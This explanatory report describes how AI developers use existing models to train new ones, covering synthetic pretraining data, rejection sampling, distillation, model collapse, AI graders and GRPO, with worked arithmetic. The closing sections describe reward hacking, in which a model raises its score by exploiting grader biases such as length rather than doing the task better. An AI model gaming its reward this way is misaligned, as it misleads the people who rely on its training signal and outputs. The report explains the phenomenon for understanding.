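# How AI developers use models to improve models: methods, secrecy and competition

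## How a language model is made, and where models now help

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers, the companies and research groups that train these models, increasingly use their existing models to build new ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this delegation of research work AI R&D (research and development) automation. Some of the work is done by agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose ideas and test them, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

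The broad order of the work is common knowledge in the field, but most of the detail is not. According to Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, the large developers used to publish their methods regularly but stopped around the time of GPT-4.

### From raw data to release

Suppose a developer is building a new model and already has last year's model. The developer starts with text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Raw web pages are mostly unusable, so engineers strip out menus and adverts, delete duplicates and filter out spam. They also decide how much of the mixture should be code, mathematics or a particular language such as Finnish. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model handles as numbers. Last year's model can help with nearly all of this. It can score pages for quality, write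 the filtering code, rewrite muddled pages clearly, or produce new text. Training data that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data.

Pretraining comes next. The new model begins as a network of billions of numbers, its parameters, set at random. *Understanding AI*, an explainer for general readers, likens them to knobs. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts every parameter very slightly to lower the penalty, and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction.

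A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Machines fail during the run, and when the penalty suddenly jumps, somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the settings. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this monitoring as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. They thought AI systems could help with it but found little data on how well. Earlier models can also write the code that makes the chips run faster, and they can help before the run begins, when researchers test ideas on many small models. Researchers can't try every idea at full size, so they compare the small models and bet that the best idea will also work best in the large one.

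A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given, so it may well respond to an exam question with more exam questions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. This usually starts with instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center at Harvard defines as training on many examples of tasks paired with correct responses. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The verifier may be a simple program, such as one that runs the model's code and checks the output, or another model, such as one that marks essays.

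Earlier models can probably help most in post-training. People once wrote most of the example answers and compared most of the attempts by hand. A model can now write the examples, invent the tasks and grade the attempts. When a new model learns directly from another model's outputs, researchers call the process distillation, the new model the student and the other model the teacher.

Testing overlaps with these stages because the developer uses the results to decide which saved version goes forward. The developer runs the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, checks for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and asks people to provoke bad behaviour. An earlier model can help by writing test questions, playing a difficult user, or reading more transcripts than any team could. The developer then releases the model through an app or a paid interface or, if it is an open-weight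 model, lets anyone download the parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in *When AI Builds AI*, the record of an expert workshop in July 2025, that companies often use new models internally for AI R&D before releasing them to the public. A model may therefore be used to develop its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

### The research cycle and Epoch AI's scale

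These stages describe what happens to the model, but they are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time, because the same activities recur at every stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work differently partly for this reason, since a task like "writing code for experiments" would otherwise appear several times. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, based its approach on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest entry to an AI researcher includes analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an engineer does.

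Epoch AI's version has more than sixty tasks in six phases, which Envisioning, a technology research site, lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a team suspects that more worked mathematics in the pretraining data would make a model better at programming. It must first decide whether to use scarce chips to test this idea rather than twenty others. It designs a fair comparison, such as two small models that differ only in the share of mathematics in their data, and builds the datasets and code. Then it runs the training. (Epoch AI's "run" phase also includes keeping the computing clusters healthy and the public service stable.) The team analyzes whether the difference between the two models is real or noise, and communicates the answer to whoever controls the next large training run.

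Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted the scale in September 2026 to measure its own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on that measurement, labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer writes all the training code by hand |
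| AL1 | Marginal help with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | A researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a software function |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A chatbot writes a short piece of code, and the engineer copies it into a text editor |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent writes whole files for a data filter; the engineer decides what to filter out and fits the files together |
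| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | An engineer points an agent at thousands of crashing training jobs, and the agent finds the cause and confirms a fix |
| AL5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement | An agent notices a failing training run at night, repairs it and restarts it, and nobody needs to check |

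The copied code and the crashing jobs are real cases from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company's work has changed. Epoch AI did not rate these cases, but they fit the wording of the levels. In the second case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. The AL5 example is imaginary. IT之家 reports that Anthropic found no AL5 in the work it measured up to August 2026, though it put Claude at AL4 for about 26% of its AI R&D.

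The step from AL3 to AL4 matters more than the wording might suggest, because the agent takes over dividing up the job. At AL3 a person still does this and coordinates the parts, so they can keep only a few jobs going, whereas at AL4 they can check on many at once.

However, Epoch AI calls its own scores quite subjective. Its task list also describes how people do research now, and an automated process might drop some of those tasks. For example, agents that share results directly don't need a memo of key takeaways, so a low score on memo-writing wouldn't hold them back.

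Tasks also differ in importance. Anthropic divides its own work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, picking the next idea). It reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. People could therefore still make most of the decisions that determine what the next model will be, even if many tasks were at AL4.

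### What "self-improvement" can mean

People use the word for processes that differ a good deal in their consequences.

A model can give a better answer by working on it for longer. Before the final answer, it writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in which it can correct mistakes and try other approaches. Its parameters do not change while it does this, so it is no more capable in the next conversation. A developer can make the gain last by training a model on the long, careful answers.

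A model can also help to build a different model. In the account above, last year's model helped only in this way, by filtering data, marking answers and repairing training jobs for its successor. The effect lasts because it ends up in the successor's parameters, but it doesn't necessarily compound. Better data might produce a successor that writes much better poetry but is no better at filtering data.

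People are both worried and excited by the possibility that an improved model becomes better at making the next improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen and colleagues (2026) define the aim as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains. They warn that repeated optimization does not show that a system has achieved this. A natural test would be to give the old and new models the same improvement task and computing budget, and see which gets further. On their reading of the evidence, systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing later ones, but unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement has not been shown.

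"Recursive self-improvement" is used loosely for a loop in which each improved system does more of the work on the next one, with people still involved. In the strict sense, the loop needs no people. AISI uses the term for full automation without human intervention. Anthropic uses it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), published on the news site Axios, defines it in much the same way.

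The strict sense of recursive self-improvement requires that no people be involved, whereas the survey's definition requires that improvements compound. A process can meet one definition without meeting the other. A script that tries out new training settings every night needs nobody to run it, but it doesn't get better at searching. If each of a company's models halved the time needed to build the next, its improvements would compound very fast, even if people were involved throughout. So a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, or that it is still far off, means little unless it is clear which definition the speaker is using.

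The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

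The argument is about design, but training a model also takes chips, electricity and time. Chan and colleagues write that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, day and night and much faster than people, and that each improvement could help produce the next. They add that shortages of compute (the capacity to train models, run them and test ideas) could slow this acceleration, as could the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Researchers use formal growth models of the loop to try to determine which effects are stronger.

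### Amdahl's law

A simpler piece of arithmetic already explains why a large speed-up in one part of the work may give a modest one overall. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let p be the share of the work that gets faster, measured by the time it took beforehand, and let s be how many times faster it gets. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

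If the original time is 1, the accelerated share p now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the original time divided by the new time.

A research project might take 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and 20 spent choosing the question and judging the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the whole project takes 28, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so coding agents alone could not speed it up more than fivefold. A tenfold speed-up would require at least 90% of the original work to get faster.

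The remaining human work also becomes a larger share of the project as the other work shrinks. The 20 days of choosing and judging were a fifth of the original project and are over 70% of the shortened one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The effect may have been somewhat worse than the law predicts, because the formula holds the unaccelerated part fixed, whereas more code means more to review. Anthropic has since added an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change, which in effect raises p.

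It is hard to say what p is for AI research as a whole. When Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, they described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation was slow. Coding agents may speed up implementation, but a project can also spend days waiting for an experiment to finish, and faster programming does not shorten that wait. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster, and notes that research may speed up by less. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for chips, staff who work five times faster finish it only about 1.7 times as fast.

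This is too pessimistic if researchers change how they work. The law applies to a fixed set of steps, but researchers have reason to choose different steps when coding takes almost no effort. They can check each experiment for bugs, try it at a tiny scale first, and drop weak ideas before they reach the large cluster. They then need fewer long runs, which removes some of the waiting that is fixed in the formula.

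## Models that write training data

Some developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens that another model wrote. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion for Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six fully open models, reports about 10 trillion. For scale, the chip designer NVIDIA used 25 trillion tokens of all kinds to pretrain the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

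The methods follow the same basic steps. The developer picks starting material, has a model generate text from it, checks the results, removes duplicates, mixes what is left with human-written data, and trains on the mixture.

### From seed to training set

Developers start from varied material, or seeds, such as web pages, textbook passages or old exam questions, because a model simply asked for a million physics questions would produce many near-copies. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had a large Qwen model write several question-and-answer pairs about each. The page supplies the facts, so the model has less to make up. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), each question had to make sense on its own, and the questions had to become deeper or harder to reason about as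 they went on. From a page about stale bread, the model might write a question about what happens to starch as a loaf cools, and then one about why bread goes stale faster in a fridge than in a freezer.

The checks that follow are often routine. For the synthetic questions in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA checked the formatting, confirmed that each item had the required parts, removed duplicates and applied filters specific to each kind of task. Exact copies are easy to find. To find paraphrases, engineers usually convert passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then drop passages that are too close to one another. They also remove anything that matches a benchmark question, since the benchmark would otherwise partly measure memorization.

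The developer then has to decide how much synthetic text to use. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex distinguishes semi-synthetic data, such as augmented web pages and corrected solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, in which a model wrote both the task and the solution. Yandex found that methods that helped in shorter training runs did not always help in longer ones. This is a problem because developers normally use smaller-scale tests to choose a mixture. The K2-Horizon team tried to account for the difference by choosing its mixture based on predicted benchmark scores for the full-size run.

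The order of training data can matter as well as the quantity. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that noisy synthetic examples diluted the better data when the researchers trained on both together. They proposed training on the synthetic examples first, as a warm-up, and on the better data last.

NVIDIA has published one of the clearer measurements of what such data can add. It generated questions from the training portions of many public datasets, added them to a 100-billion-token continuation of pretraining, and compared the scores:

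| Test | Without the synthetic questions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Coding, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Commonsense understanding | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

NVIDIA did not generate questions from the test portions, so the GPQA gain is not simple leakage. But NVIDIA describes the data as benchmark-oriented, and some of the gain may come from practice with that style of question. A user asking the model for help with a chemistry experiment might notice much less improvement.

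A developer can train on data written by another developer's model. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose science questions were generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models over several rounds. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset must meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

### Rewriting web pages

DatologyAI's output for Arcee was mostly rephrased web text, which made up about 6.5 trillion tokens. It also produced about 1 trillion tokens in languages other than English by similar means, and about 800 billion tokens of code.

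Developers use models to rewrite text because good text is scarce and repeating it helps only up to a point. A model trained on the same paragraph about tides ten times may learn the wording better than the physics. A rewriting model can turn that paragraph into a lesson, a dialogue, and a set of questions and answers, all with the same facts. It may rewrite long pages in sections, since models tend to shorten long documents when they rewrite them whole. A check then compares each version with the original to catch invented or missing facts.

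The gain from training on rewritten text may come from the rewriter's own knowledge, because a strong model can add facts and explanations that the original page never contained. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested this with EntiGraph, a method that picks out the people, things and ideas in a document and writes new passages about how they relate. The experiment replaced the strong generator, GPT-4-Turbo, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one in training. Accuracy on questions about the documents still rose by roughly the same number of points each time the amount of synthetic text doubled, and it had not levelled off at 334 million tokens. Even with the same generator, simple rephrasing improved accuracy at a different rate from EntiGraph, so the way of rewriting matters too.

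This is good evidence that presenting a document in varied ways helps a model learn its contents. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, where the corpus is tens of thousands of times larger and already presents many facts in many ways.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has been more wary. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it filtered out batches of auto-generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality from repeated training on model output. It also removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models for the successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek regards such text as "implicit duplication" that mostly restates existing information and may harm the model over a long training run.

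These filters are compatible with DatologyAI's approach, because a company that chooses both the source text and the model that rewrites it has far more control than one that scrapes model-written text from the web. But DeepSeek's reasoning about restated information seems to count against some deliberate rewriting too. To settle this, a developer would need two full-size training runs that differed only in the rewritten text, which would be very expensive.

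### Keeping only checked answers

For problems with a definite answer, a developer can have a model attempt each one several times, check the attempts with a verifier, and train only on those that pass. Researchers call this rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning on checked answers also uses repeated attempts and a verifier, but updates the model while it is still generating attempts.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the developer gets at least one correct answer 94% of the time. (If the 30% is an average over some problems that the model always solves and others that it never solves, extra attempts achieve much less.)

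Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. Let p be the model's success rate and f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then

wrong share of accepted data = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

For 1,000 problems with eight attempts each, this gives:

| | 30% success rate | 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,400 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5,600 | 7,920 |
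| Wrong answers that pass | 112 | 158 |
| Wrong share of accepted data | about 4% | about 66% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but on the hard problems wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1. Even if the verifier accepts only a small fraction of the wrong answers, they can outnumber the correct ones it accepts. To bring the wrong share back down to 4%, it would have to accept only about one in 2,100 wrong answers, making it over forty times stricter. More attempts would not reduce the wrong share. With 284 attempts per problem, the developer would again have a 94% chance of at least one correct answer, but would on average accept about three correct answers and between five and six wrong ones.

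A verifier that was good enough for last year's problems may be useless for the ones a developer most wants to train on next. Wen and colleagues name the quality of feedback as one of the central constraints on self-improvement, and this limitation is part of the reason.

*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows how the difficulty can stay hidden. Researchers gave 15,133 logic questions to the model Qwen3-32B and kept an answer only if it chose the correct option. They kept 14,882, or 98.3%, evidently because the questions were easy for this model. The questions were also multiple choice, and if a question has four options, a blind guess passes a quarter of the time, however bad the reasoning before it. If the model could truly solve such questions only 1% of the time and guessed otherwise, about 96% of the accepted answers would be lucky guesses.

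Rejection sampling also skews the data towards problems the model already solves well. If half the problems have a 90% success rate and the other half 5%, about 95% of the correct answers come from the easy half. Developers can limit this by capping the number of answers they keep per problem, or by sampling more answers to the hard ones.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has the best-known early recipe. DeepSeek first trained an intermediate model with reinforcement learning, then had it write many solutions and kept the correct ones, discarding chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions, fine-tuned its base model on all 800,000, and then did another round of reinforcement learning.

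Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses a similar loop in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It fine-tunes the model on selected attempts at visual tasks from reinforcement learning, then begins the next stage of reinforcement learning with richer examples. Moonshot calls this a "self-improving data pipeline", though the gains do not necessarily compound.

### Distillation within one developer

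DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0%. At that size, training on a strong model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning.

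A student that copies a teacher's finished solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. Many developers therefore use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line indicate how to continue from there.

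Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common penalty at each position is

Σ s(v) ln[s(v)/t(v)]

where s(v) and t(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The penalty is zero when they agree. If the student is evenly split between "sine" and "cosine" while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 0.51. This is much more information than a single pass or fail at the end of an answer.

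DeepSeek and Moonshot now use distillation to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained the final version of V4.1-Flash on the output probabilities of over 40 teachers, because the best teacher for each subject might come from a different stage of development. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot distilled nine teachers into one model, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort. Training specialists lets separate teams improve coding or office work without worrying at each step about damaging the model's other abilities.

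It is hard to say how much this contributed. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, but attributes the gain to changes in architecture, training and data together.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a separate model to write questions suited to a particular student and teacher. With these questions, the student scored roughly 35% on a coding benchmark, slightly above the teacher's 33.7%. The results were worse when the stronger teacher wrote the questions without special training. Questions that looked harder didn't always teach more. In one example, a simple synthetic question gave about 1.5 times as strong a signal per token as a real mathematics problem, and the student's answer was much shorter.

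*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* found that distillation helps most when training data are scarce, and helps less as the supply grows.

### Simulated tool use

Training an agent requires records of whole tasks, which researchers call trajectories. A trajectory for handling a refund would include the customer's request, the search for the order, an error from the payment system, a second attempt and the final message. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers must synthesize the whole trajectory because a single question and answer leaves out the decisions in between. It also says that they keep only trajectories that pass verification.

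In a typical simulation, one model plays the customer, another acts as the agent, and a third may imitate the company's software. A judge then checks the outcome against criteria written in advance, such as whether the right person received the right amount. Developers can also make trajectories by expanding existing ones, letting an agent work step by step in a real environment, or exploring several branches and keeping those that succeed. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists datasets ranging from 126,486 examples with GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher to 2,400 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

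Models write some training data from ordinary documents. A software manual explains what a tool does and the steps for using it, but doesn't show anyone using it. *MidTool* (2026) used a Qwen model to turn such documents into exercises in choosing tools, filling in their inputs and asking for missing details. *MidTool* also created sessions directly from tool interfaces that a program could run, and these sessions are better suited to teaching planning and execution.

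Simulated sessions alone can teach a model some skill at using tools. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training on such sessions at three difficulty levels, from using a single tool under constraints to completing long tasks with branches and error recovery. The model reached 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of tool use in conversation, without dedicated reinforcement learning. For coding agents, Alibaba generated sessions with six different agent frameworks and a large Qwen model as teacher. The student model's scores within a given framework rose consistently as it trained on more of these sessions.

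DeepSeek bases its simulations on real use. Employees and outside partners use its latest model for routine work and can choose to return records of what happened. DeepSeek then builds imitation tools that copy the formats, responses and restrictions of the real ones. It also recreates situations in which employees reported that the model failed, so the model can practise on them.

DeepSeek, which is known for its algorithms, says that it introduced no new ones in post-training V4.1-Flash, and that better synthetic data and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains". Keeping the training method fixed makes data a likely explanation. But DeepSeek also shows scores rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and a larger supply of tasks makes longer training possible. Its figures don't separate the effect of better tasks from that of the extra compute. The Decoder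 reports that Alibaba's team similarly attributed Qwen3.5's gains, which were largest in agent skills, to much more reinforcement learning in more varied and difficult environments.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. They repeated this for several generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a passage about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Rare events disappeared from the output and the models' behaviour narrowed, according to *Context Collapse* (2026).

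Rare material disappears first because a finite sample tends to miss it. If one page in 100,000 concerns a certain disease, a sample of 50,000 pages may well contain none, and the next model cannot learn about the disease from it. Errors also accumulate because each model learns the previous one's mistakes. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models can remain fluent while becoming less factually accurate, which makes the damage easy to overlook.

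The result depends heavily on discarding the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the models declined much less. *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models got steadily worse when new synthetic data replaced the old data at each generation. Adding the synthetic data to all the earlier data, including the human data, prevented the collapse.

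A simple calculation shows how errors accumulate when each generation learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose the task is to estimate a population's average height from n people, and the variance of individual heights is σ². The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If each later estimate is based only on n heights simulated from the previous one, it adds another σ²/n. The kth estimate therefore has an error variance of kσ²/n, which grows without limit as k increases.

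If the samples accumulate, the kth sample is 1/k of the data, so only 1/k of its random error carries into the average, which adds σ²/(nk²) to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), so the error stays bounded however long the process continues. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a result of this form for linear regression.

The calculation also suggests another way to bound the error besides keeping human data. If each generation discards the old sample but draws k² times as many simulated people, the same sum appears and the error is again bounded. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three things that stability depends on: the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained, and how the sample size changes. A November 2026 paper, *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, gives an exact criterion for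 the case of repeatedly fitting a bell curve.

Other theoretical work is much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop generalisation from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can be enough. These results seem hard to reconcile with capable models trained on trillions of synthetic tokens.

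The conflict is partly over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse and still be better than its predecessor. A developer that has run out of good human text would care more about whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing. *Context Collapse* also cites a critique that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups.

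The pipelines in use also differ from the original experiment by adding information that the generating model did not supply. Running generated code shows whether it works, and a seed document provides outside material. Repeated training is therefore less dangerous where the checks are good, and trouble seems more likely on the hard problems with weak verifiers.

Even accurate checks do not prevent the loss of variety, because a correct answer to an easy problem passes as readily as a correct answer to a rare, difficult one. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites 2026 work in which biased selection of samples accelerated collapse. Developers that filter strictly for quality may therefore need to protect some unusual human text from their filters.

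## Models that grade answers and set tasks

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a great many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. People could not mark that many, so programs and models do most of the marking, and models increasingly write the problems too.

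### AI feedback

At first, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a preference model to predict their choices and score new answers. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of these people with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a list of roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

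The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic trains a preference model on these choices and uses its scores in reinforcement learning.

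Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm, partly because it explained its refusals instead of dodging the question. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. On 438 test comparisons, models of up to 52 billion parameters were slightly less accurate than preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, although reasoning step by step before choosing narrowed the gap.

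DeepSeek used its V3 model in a similar way to judge helpfulness for R1. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, about 66,000, and made sure the winners were not longer than the losers overall.

Many graders now score an answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that particular question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something undesirable, and

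reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of the weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for stating when to call a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids and −4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that says when to call a doctor but recommends neither fluids nor aspirin scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 5/12, or about 0.42. A blank answer would score 4/12, or about 0.33.

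### Group-relative training

A score of 0.75 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Earlier methods dealt with this by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. DeepSeek removed the second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and the attempts serve as a standard for one another:

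advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A cap limits how much one update can change any token's probability, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy.

Take eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give:

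| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method.

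When all eight attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Identical rewards are common. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and if it solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight succeed in 66% of groups.

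*DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards such groups and samples new problems until the batch is full, which let it reach the same performance in fewer training steps. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding these groups steers training towards problems of middling difficulty, and instead makes more attempts at harder problems. With 64 attempts at the 1% problem, the chance of at least one success rises from 8% to 47%, but this takes eight times as much computation.

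Training can improve a model greatly when a program can check its answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without example solutions, and rewarded only correct final answers and the right format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded none of this directly.

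### When the grader is wrong

A grader that is itself a model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning finds them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

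Random noise in a grader's scores tends to average out over many attempts. A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt's score also does no harm under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes it. Biases are dangerous when they favour some attempts over others, for instance for being longer or sounding more confident.

Even a small bias of this kind can strongly affect training, because GRPO rescales the differences in scores within each group of answers. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers and the judge gives 0.6 to the two longest and 0.5 to the rest. The standard deviation is only 0.043, so the advantages are +1.73 for the two longest answers and −0.58 for the others, the same as if two answers had been right and six wrong. Since the answers are equally good, all the model learns from this group is to favor length.

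The problem is worse if the grader makes the same errors as the model being trained. Some systems have no outside verifier and reward agreement among the model's own answers, an option described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025). If six of eight attempts make the same mistake, those six get +0.58 each and the two correct ones get −1.73, so training pushes hardest against the right answer.

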